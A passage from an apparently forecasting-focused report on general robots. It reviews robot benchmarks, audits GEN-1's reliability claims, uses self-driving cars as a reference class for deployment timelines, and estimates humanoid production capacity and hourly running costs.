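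*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, which gives some evidence of how well simulated scores predict real performance. I ranked the ten policies that took both tests by their average score on each, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. InternVLA-A1 was eighth of the ten in simulation and second on real robots. Some of the mismatch comes from noise, since each policy had only ten attempts at each real task, and the real tasks also differed from the simulated ones. Simulated scores can separate strong policies from weak ones, but a gain of a few points is poor evidence that a policy will do better at real work.

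RoboDojo's main score gives partial credit, so it can exceed the share of tasks a robot completes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* raised the best simulated score from 13.07 to 20.07 out of 100, while the share of tasks completed rose from 8.8% to 13.9%. Expert operators controlling the same simulated robot completed 76%. Scores also fall sharply when the scene changes. With new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects, the previous leader's score on one group of tasks fell from 21.98 to 1.57.

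Chen and colleagues verify a result only if it comes from their official system, holds up on hidden layouts, and has its code and model released. Xiaomi ran its own evaluation and promised to release its code later, so its score did not meet those conditions when it appeared.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

RoboArena lets an evaluator set up any scene and invent a task instead of copying a standard scene. The evaluator runs two anonymous policies one after the other from the same starting position, scores each one's progress and picks a winner. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons of seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm. Atreya and colleagues also ran every policy on every task to get a reference ranking. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this reference than rankings from conventional tests at a single site.

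RoboColosseum extends the method to several kinds of robot. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on the easiest tasks to 0.4% on the hardest.

Three of the eight systems were frontier models that controlled the robot without training on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points further through their tasks, on average, than the specialized policies they faced, while Grok 4.7 fell 7.5 points short of its opponents. These results support ameliakmichael's suggestion that frontier models could control robots themselves, although none did so reliably.

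Because each comparison uses a different task, Nguyen and colleagues estimate ability and difficulty together:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Elo-style ratings measure ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A policy that succeeds at 10% of tasks of a given difficulty would need about 1,180 more points to succeed at 99% of them.

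The ratings only measure policies relative to others in the pool, so they can't be compared across years unless some old policies stay in it. Raw success rates can't be compared either, since evaluators can set harder tasks as robots improve. The rankings also need a lot of data, about 1,100 comparisons to match 90% of the final ordering and about 4,800 to match 95%. On the cheapest arm, rankings from two halves of the test sites put only 59% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%.

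Results for π0.5 show how much a success rate depends on the test. Before each test, the testers trained the model on demonstrations for their own setup.

| Test of π0.5 | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks on a humanoid | Nguyen and colleagues | 0% |
| 42 simulated tasks | Chen and colleagues | 6.9% |
| 18 real tasks | Chen and colleagues | 12.8% |
| 50 simulated kitchen tasks | Nasiriany and colleagues | 16.9% |
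| Four new household and packing tasks, 36 hours of data | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 40% |
| Five tasks on a research arm | Nguyen and colleagues | 84% |
| Five tasks on a two-armed robot | Nguyen and colleagues | 93.6% |

The top and bottom rows come from the same 2026 study, so a forecaster who mistook them for results from successive years would infer a large advance that did not happen.

### What autonomous robots can do

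For their February 2026 Epoch AI review, Rivière and Denain defined 14 tasks, looked for the best robot at each one, and judged its reliability, speed, cost and ability to transfer to new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a script or have a human operator.

Each task received one of five ratings. "Early research" means robots have shown only fragments of the task, and "significant limits" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings. "Pilot" means real use in a limited area or role, and "production" means commercial use with proven value.

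| Task | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the whole job; battery maker CATL claims 99% on easily reached connectors |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws |
| Insert keys, cards and other small objects | Significant limits | Robots turn keys and lace shoes, typically 3 to 5 times slower than people, without transfer to new objects |
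| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Figure claims 95% accuracy over an uncut hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed; roboticists put such systems above 99% |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat and make sandwiches, but none has learned new recipes from a few examples |
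| Water plants | Significant limits | A humanoid pours water but spills it and wets the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots load dishwashers or wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has pulled the bag from an indoor bin and closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for businesses, and 99% passed quality checks |
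| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 worked in unfamiliar homes but often failed on the first try |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs run at Narita Airport, possibly on fixed routes |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones serve small zones |
| Navigate underwater | Production | Submersibles inspect pipes and cables commercially |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot, but only one of the 11 manipulation tasks had. That task was warehouse picking, where companies design the space to suit the robot. Navigation requires less precision, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

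The ratings are judgments, and much of the evidence comes from company demonstrations. Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly because enough demonstrations existed to assess them, which probably leaves out many tasks that robots cannot attempt. Because they took the best robot for each task, the table does not describe what any single machine can do. The table is useful for forecasting because its task definitions are specific enough for someone to repeat the review every year.

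### Auditing GEN-1

Two months after that review, Generalist announced that its GEN-1 model had achieved "mastery of simple physical tasks". The company claimed, based only on its own measurements, that the model averaged 99% success on tasks where earlier models managed 64%, worked about three times as fast as the best earlier systems, and used about one hour of robot data per task.

Generalist showed six tasks but compared success rates between models on only three. GEN-0 succeeded 50% of the time at servicing robot vacuums, 81% at folding boxes and 62% at packing phones. These rates average to the quoted 64%. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, but doesn't say how many. It used the November 2025 version of GEN-0 as its baseline, although it had already demonstrated an improved version on a similar phone-packing task.

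The claim that GEN-1 is faster rests on two tasks. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each took about 34 seconds. The box times cover only the period from the first folding touch to the finished fold. GEN-1 also packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Neither result is a comparison with people.

GEN-1's hour of robot data is in addition to half a million hours of recordings from people. The model also learns from its own experience, and Generalist does not specify whether that practice counts toward the hour.

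**Number of trials.** Generalist gives no trial counts for its percentages, but it does report how many times in a row GEN-1 did some tasks without human intervention. If a robot's true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. To claim at least p with 95% confidence after a run without failures, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 independent trials without a failure. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the requirement for 99% to about 473 trials.

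| GEN-1 task | Run without intervention | Success rate the run supports |
|---|---|---|
| Folding t-shirts | 86 | 96.6% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 | 97.0% |
| Folding boxes | Over 200 | 98.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 | 98.5% |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 | 99.8% |

Only block packing supports 99% reliability on its own. The table also assumes that every attempt in a run succeeded and that Generalist planned each run in advance. If Generalist filmed several runs and published the longest, the true rates could be lower. A robot with exactly 99% reliability would fold 200 boxes without a failure only 13% of the time.

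GEN-1 is good evidence that a robot can repeat some short jobs with success rates in the high nineties after little task-specific training. Generalist reported no success rates for unfamiliar homes or workplaces, so the result cannot be compared with RoboColosseum's 13%.

### Longer jobs and smaller tests

A robot's reliability falls quickly when it has to chain short jobs together. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a failure at any step ruins the job, a 20-step job succeeds 0.99^20, or 82%, of the time. Reaching 99% on the whole job would take 99.95% on each step.

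RoboCasa365 shows the same pattern at a much lower level. After training on tasks of each length, a policy completed 24.5% of tasks with two or three stages, 11.3% of those with four or five, and 4.3% of those with six or more. Each figure implies a success rate of very roughly 60% per stage. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better on long tasks than multiplying its per-stage success rates would predict. Generalist reports that GEN-1 corrects its mistakes, for example by putting down a badly held washer and picking it up again, but does not measure how often.

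Small tests cannot establish high reliability. RoboDojo's real-robot test uses ten attempts per task. If all ten succeed, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is at least 74%. With 25 successes in 25 attempts, that lower bound rises to 89%. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. A tester needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

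### Building a usable trend

A forecaster can still build a series for robots, but most of it has to start now.

1. **Fix the tasks.** Choose a list, define success for each task and leave both unchanged for several years. Rivière and Denain's 14 definitions are a good start for a yearly review, and RoboColosseum has 20 tasks with written success criteria. Hidden variations, like RoboDojo's, make it harder for developers to tune their robots to the test.

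2. **Measure success at a stated speed.** Count an attempt as a success only if the robot finishes within a set multiple of a competent person's time, such as three times. Current benchmarks have time limits but rarely tie them to human speed. Rivière and Denain give rough speed ratios for most of their tasks, though usually without a success rate at that speed.

3. **Record interventions.** Report how often a person has to help, per hour and per 100 tasks. Self-driving developers publish such counts, but there is little comparable data for manipulation. Dyna reported a 24-hour run in which its robot folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success and no interventions. Goldberg's rough figure for parcels dropped by Ambi's machines is too imprecise to track.

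4. **Test in untrained settings.** Use buildings and objects that are missing from the training data, and report the worst sites as well as the average. RoboColosseum's 124 sites are the broadest source, while Xiaomi's results in unfamiliar homes cover only four tasks. Three hundred trials in one room do not establish 99% reliability across homes, so the number of sites matters as well as the number of trials.

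5. **Keep old policies in the test.** Run at least two earlier policies in every round. RoboArena and RoboColosseum both used the same type of research arm, so rerunning some of the 2025 policies at today's sites would connect the two.

6. **Fit the odds of success, not the percentage.** A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while a rise from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The logarithm of the odds treats these gains appropriately and cannot produce a forecast above 100%.

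RoboColosseum's autumn 2026 results could be the first point in such a series for manipulation in unfamiliar places. A second round would give a rate of progress, and a third would begin to show whether that rate was steady.

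## Self-driving cars as a reference class

Robotics has no long series of comparable scores, so forecasters need another way to estimate how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a working product. One option is a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one. Self-driving cars are the closest case, because they have gone from demonstration to a paid public service on streets not designed for them.

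### From demonstration to paid service

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. He also said that in about 2014, a car from the Google project that became Waymo drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought at the time that the product was very close. According to strangecosmos's Substack post *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Waymo began gradually removing its safety drivers in 2020.

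Waymo served six US metropolitan areas in February 2026. In early September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It therefore reached its tenth city between those dates.

| Stage | Date | Years since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration on roads | 1986 | – |
| Near-perfect drive for a visitor | About 2014 | 28 |
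| Waymo starts removing safety drivers | 2020 | 6 |
| Waymo reaches ten US cities | 2026 | 6 |

Companies planned for much faster growth. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 vehicles from Chrysler and Jaguar, but strangecosmos puts Waymo's commercial fleet at about 2,000 in August 2025. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021. General Motors suspended its Cruise robotaxis in late 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed the service in December 2024. Waymo said in February 2026 that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. By 30 October it operated in 15 US cities, about nine more than in February, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

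Growth has nevertheless sped up. Waymo had about 600 vehicles in 2020. Bloomberg's city estimates for September 2026, reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Within a week in late October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

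Waymo's largest rival is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results. Baidu is still testing in some of those cities, such as London. In the United States, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, ranked Amazon's Zoox a very distant second to Waymo and did not count Tesla's robotaxis as a real service.

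Even Waymo has not clearly met the cost condition in the physical automation target. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other businesses, so these figures don't show how much Waymo itself lost. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

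People also still help the cars remotely. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and Brooks describes intersections full of waiting Waymos. A forecaster should expect early general robots to rely on similar help.

### What Waymo's scaling study found

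Waymo also has a scaling law for driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Their model receives a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users, but no camera images. It predicts how eight road users, including the Waymo car, will move over the next 11 seconds.

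The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of training compute. At each level they compared small models trained on more examples with large models trained on fewer, and found the size that gave the lowest error. The best results followed

error = a × C^(−b) + floor

where C is training compute. This curve fitted significantly better than a power law without a floor. The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are on the road, in which case no amount of compute would remove it. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs caused it.

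They also measured how to divide a larger compute budget, C, between model size and training data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples to C^0.44. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many examples. They summarize this as growing the model 1.5 times as fast as the data.

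At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of driving to see the less common situations. A model's small size helps it run quickly on a car's own computer.

The researchers tested whether lower prediction error meant better driving by giving each model a route and letting it drive through 30-second simulated scenes, in which its choices affected what happened next (a closed-loop test). A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models with more pretraining compute failed less often, and the trend resembled the one for prediction error.

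Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute range is too narrow to show that failures follow a power law. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* draws the stronger conclusion that more data and compute can improve performance on real roads. That is plausible, but the study tested driving only in simulation.

The study also estimates that ten miles of observing other road users were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. That is 3.3 to 5 observed miles per demonstrated mile, close to the roughly 4 hours of human video per robot hour calculated from *Open-HumanWAM*. Waymo's cars recorded both kinds of driving, so footage from other cameras would probably be worth less.

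In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained models to plan a car's path for the next three seconds directly from the images of three cameras. The training datasets ranged from 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. They trained and tested in separate regions, so a model could not do well by memorizing places. Once the datasets were large, the larger network improved faster with more data than the smaller one at lane keeping, lane changes and turns.

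Their data illustrates why driving models need so many hours. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%, so 8,192 hours contain only about 250 hours of lane changes. Forecasters should not combine the two studies into one curve, because the models receive different inputs and the researchers measured different errors.

### Why the cars still took so long

Waymo published its scaling study about five years after it began removing safety drivers, so the study could not have helped anyone predict when that would happen. The study also describes average error, whereas a robotaxi company has to worry about rare failures. If 99.99% of Waymo's 15 million rides in 2025 had gone well, 1,500 would still have gone wrong. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted by Strangecosmos, says that something a person might experience once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every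 week or month.

Karpathy calls progress in self-driving a "march of nines". Reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration may need only one nine, but he thinks each extra nine takes the same amount of work. He estimates, without being sure of the number, that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

A scaling law shows when the march would keep a steady pace. Each nine cuts failures tenfold, which takes 10^(1/b) times the data. If the data grows by a factor g every year, then

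years per nine = 1 ÷ (b × log₁₀ g)

At an exponent of 0.3, as on the Xiaomi curve, each additional nine would take about 3.5 years if data grew ninefold each year and 7 years if it tripled each year. If a company collected the same number of hours every year, each nine would take much longer than the one before. Better methods would shorten all these times.

Strangecosmos gives a more pessimistic explanation. Waymo restricts its cars to approved streets, keeps detailed maps up to date and uses remote staff to help the cars, and strangecosmos suspects that its engineers also tailor the software to each neighbourhood. On this view, the approach doesn't scale. Waymo's growth from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities in about eight months of 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it doesn't show that the cars could manage without maps or remote help.

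Making the service economical and earning public trust also took time. Waymo could have ordered many more vehicles under its 2018 deals, so manufacturing did not limit its fleet. Karpathy thinks Waymo has kept its fleet small mainly because the service is uneconomical.

### Paul Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has published an account of his mistaken forecasts about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people in ten US cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023, and he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

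Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been a reasonable forecast on the 2016 evidence, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field. His main lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to deploy is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest. He also decided to give sceptical forecasts only somewhat more weight, since an event with even odds fails to happen half the time.

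He disputes the common story that experts were wildly overoptimistic. Most of the people he consulted thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving thought it was crazy. The optimism came from company valuations, headlines and Elon Musk. A forecaster should therefore compare predicted dates for robots with what engineers expected of self-driving cars, as well as with what companies promised.

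Christiano also warns against concluding from this one example that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because a driver has to make a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them. Software engineers can test their work before anyone uses it. In some physical jobs, robots can also fix their mistakes, for example by refolding a shirt, but they cannot undo a spill on a laptop.

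His forecasts were closer than the lost bets suggest. Waymo reached ten cities about three years after his deadline, so what he expected to take about seven and a half years took a little over ten, or roughly 1.4 times as long. In July 2023 he gave a median of another two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest US cities. That implied January 2026, which was only months too early. Forecasting the spread of a service that already worked in one city was easier than forecasting from a demonstration.

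### How general robots differ

| Difference | Effect on the date for general robots |
|---|---|
| A dropped cup costs less than a crash | Earlier |
| Driving is one task, while physical work includes thousands | Later |
| Drivers produce data as a by-product, while developers must usually pay for robot data | Later |
| Governments regulate road vehicles closely, and many workplaces less so | Earlier |
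| Newer models start from stronger pretraining | Earlier |
| Carmakers already sold reliable cars, while robot hands are still immature | Later |

The strongest reason to expect an earlier date than self-driving cars suggest is probably that many robot mistakes do little harm. A laundry robot that fails once in 100 attempts may be worth buying, but nobody would accept a taxi that crashed once in 100 trips. This advantage is smaller for jobs such as lifting patients, cooking on a gas stove or wiring a building, so a forecaster should weight it by the share of hours in jobs where mistakes do little harm. Any advantage from lighter regulation also depends on the job, because a robot that works near children or patients will face more scrutiny than one in a warehouse.

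The number of tasks is the strongest reason to expect general robots to take longer than self-driving cars. Waymo could spend years improving one skill, but a general robot must become reliable enough to be useful at many. The delay would be shorter if one model learned many tasks together, so that adding a task was like Waymo adding a city.

Patel suggests that a company might soon find entering a new domain about as hard as taking a working self-driving car to another city. Self-driving developers spent much of their time building reliable perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar situations, and he thinks today's pretrained models supply a good deal of both. Karpathy doubts that they supply so much, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps. He also thinks that work in the physical world is far harder to change quickly than software. The low success rates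 in *RoboColosseum* support Karpathy's view for now.

Self-driving cars have a data advantage that grows with use. Apollo Go's cars drove 34 million kilometres in a quarter, or about 370,000 a day. Baidu's new simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The cars therefore cover more than three times the simulator's maximum while serving customers. General robots do not yet have a comparable source of data.

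### A base-rate estimate

The two stages after the near-perfect drive are the more useful guide. Self-driving cars took six years to get from that drive to the first removal of safety drivers, and six more to reach ten cities. The 28 years from the first demonstration to the near-perfect drive are a poor guide, because robot arms have also been demonstrated for decades.

The calculation starts from the year when general robots reached the point that Waymo's predecessor reached around 2014. The best candidate is 2026, because GEN-1's results that April showed success rates in the high nineties, in percent, on simple tasks. This choice is generous to robots, since Karpathy's drive took place on ordinary streets, while robots still failed most of their attempts in *RoboColosseum*'s homes and workplaces.

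Without adjustments, the first general robot service with no person standing by would arrive in 2032, and robots would reach the equivalent of Waymo's position today in 2038. The adjusted cases change the length of each stage:

- **Fast:** Each stage takes half as long, or three years. Many chores need two or three nines of reliability, while driving needs perhaps five or more. Stronger pretraining and lighter regulation also help.
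- **Slow:** Each stage takes one and a half times as long, or nine years, and the first starts in 2028. Developers have to buy most of their data, improve robot hands and cover thousands of tasks. The multiplier is a judgment, close to the 1.4 by which Christiano's first forecast fell short.

| Case | First service without a person standing by | Equivalent of Waymo in 2026 | After one more stage of equal length |
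|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Unadjusted | 2032 | 2038 | 2044 |
| Slow | 2037 | 2046 | 2055 |

The last column is the closest to the physical automation target, which is more than half of working hours. Waymo has not reached the equivalent for driving. It has a few thousand cars in a country with more than 280 million vehicles, and its costs may still exceed its revenue. Nobody knows how long that last stage takes, so giving it the same length as the others is an assumption.

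One case cannot show how much these times vary. Halving or doubling the unadjusted 12 years to reach Waymo's current position gives dates from 2032 to 2050, so the slow case is not extreme. Using the leading company is reasonable because the forecast concerns the first developer to succeed. But Waymo's parent company could pay for years of losses, and robot developers without such a backer may run out of money between the demonstration and the product.

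A forecaster can use the first stage to choose between the cases. A paid robot service that handles varied chores in unfamiliar homes by 2029, without a person in the room, would be evidence for the fast case. If companies still send a worker with every robot in 2033, the unadjusted dates are too early.

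## How fast capable robots could be built

The base-rate estimate relied on a guess about how long the last stage would take, from a working service to machines that do most physical work. Forecasters can estimate part of that stage separately. If a developer already had a robot policy good enough for most manual jobs, the remaining delay would depend on how fast factories could make robots, what each robot cost to run, and how quickly customers could put the robots to work.

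### Production in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière start from the number of robots that manufacturers already make and from the growth rate between 2022 and 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
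| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |

More recent figures for arms fit this trend. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. This growth implies that annual installations double about every nine years.

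The humanoid trend is much less reliable. Extending it would give about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, a figure that Denain and Rivière call speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and sales for research and marketing are a poor guide to demand for working robots. The trend is still some evidence, because low demand has given manufacturers little reason to invest in automated production lines.

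Growth has slowed a little in 2026. The market-research firm Counterpoint put installations of humanoid robots in 2025 at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports over 16,000 more in the third quarter. If the 2026 total reaches 50,000 to 55,000, the doubling time would be about seven months.

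Other counts for the first half of the year differ by a factor of two. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide, while Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives more than 40,000 from China alone. Some of the difference probably arises because some counts exclude wheeled humanoids. A forecaster should therefore calculate growth from one firm's figures only.

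Few of these robots do manual work. Manufacturing and warehousing accounted for 18% of first-half shipments in Counterpoint's data, or about 4,000 robots. IT之家 reports that third-quarter growth came mainly from theme parks, shops and guided tours, and that factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

### Growth after a jump in demand

A robot that could do most manual jobs would attract far more buyers. To estimate how manufacturers would respond, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden shock raised demand for a complex product. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock.

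| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

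They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the rubber and drone cases. They then suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months (2.5-fold a year). Three years later, output would be

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ = about 9 million a year

At a ratio of 2.2 it would be about 33 million. Their own rounded range is 10 to 30 million.

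The starting point still looks reasonable. Humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there gives about 230,000 a year at the end of 2027. The ratios are harder to defend, because most of the wartime industries were growing slowly before the shock and had more room to speed up. US tank production was the only case already growing as fast as humanoid production would be, and its ratio gives about 16 million a year.

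### Factories and parts

Past growth rates don't show what would limit manufacturers, so Denain and Rivière also estimated the limits directly. One is the time needed to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

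Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This estimate is based on Agility Robotics' planned output for its humanoid factory, cut by 40% to allow for optimism. The factory now makes 150 to 500 robots a year, against a target of 10,000. Car plants make a similar number of vehicles per square foot to the reduced robot figure, which gives the estimate some support.

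Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a joint's slow, strong movement, are the parts most likely to run short. Suppliers make about 3 million of one main type, the planetary reducer, each year, and the humanoid whose cost Denain and Rivière estimated needs six. Even if every planetary reducer went into a humanoid, production could not exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would set the next limit at about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

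McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* instead identifies planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong straight push, as the worse risk. They come from a few specialized makers with long lead times. Denain and Rivière calculate that current output of the screws would supply 1.5 million humanoids. The two rankings are compatible, because a part can be plentiful today and still be the hardest to make more of. McKinsey also warns about magnets, because China does 90% of the world's processing of the rare-earth metals in them.

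Reducer makers can expand production because their tolerances are measured in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Building capacity would take up much of 2028, so their final estimates for the end of 2030 are lower than the wartime ratios imply. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler hands. The research firm that WAM cites expects half a million in 2030, but its forecast doesn't assume a leap in capability.

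### What a robot would cost to run

Buyers also need robots to be cheap. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, applies a learning curve, the pattern in which the cost of a product falls by a steady percentage each time production doubles. He starts from $100,000 per humanoid and about 10,000 made a year, and borrows a 20% fall per doubling from solar energy. Output of 10 million a year is ten doublings away:

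$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ = about $11,000

The result is very sensitive to the 20% figure. Todd notes that estimates for other industries run from 5%, which would give a price of about $60,000, to 40%, which would give about $600.

Early evidence suggests a slower fall in price. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports that the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600 while half-year shipments rose 5.3-fold. The price therefore fell about 9% per doubling of shipments, and ten doublings at that rate would lower the price of a $100,000 robot only to about $40,000. But the average includes many small robots made for shows, so a change in the mix of models could have affected it as much as cheaper manufacturing.

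Todd assumes that the robot works around the clock for three years and that maintenance costs a third of its price each year. On these assumptions, the robot costs under $1 an hour, including electricity. He expects the cost of running the AI, which he put at up to $10 an hour, to become negligible within six years.

Hands could raise the price considerably. By McKinsey's count, Tesla's Optimus has 28 motorized joints in its body and 50 more in its hands, and such joints make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Few companies make dexterous hands in large numbers. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a leading maker, has produced just over 15,000, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots. A reader of Todd's post objected that surgical robots, which are still built by hand in laboratories, are a better comparison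 than cars.

Todd leaves out installation. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes Agility's robots moving containers in Amazon warehouses, where safety concerns still keep them partly separated from people. Customers may therefore have to rearrange their sites, and the learning curve in robot manufacturing won't reduce that cost much. The harder case below assumes that dexterous hands double the price, that the robot works 20 hours a day, and that installation costs an illustrative $30,000.

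| Cost per hour | Todd's assumptions | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $0.42 ($11,000 price) | $1.00 ($22,000 price) |
| Maintenance | $0.42 | $1.00 |
| Installation | Not included | $1.37 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Total per robot hour | About $0.90 | About $3.40 |
| Total per hour of human work, at a quarter of human speed | About $3.50 | About $14 |

Speed affects the cost of robot work more than any single item in the table. A robot that costs $3.40 an hour and works as fast as a person is far cheaper than a worker in a rich country. At a quarter of that speed, it takes $13.60 to do what a person does in an hour, which is about what a low-paid worker there costs. A quarter of human speed is near the fast end of the range that Epoch AI found for today's robots. Remote help would add $2 per robot-hour if one supervisor, paid $20 an hour, watched ten robots.

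### Robots compared with workers

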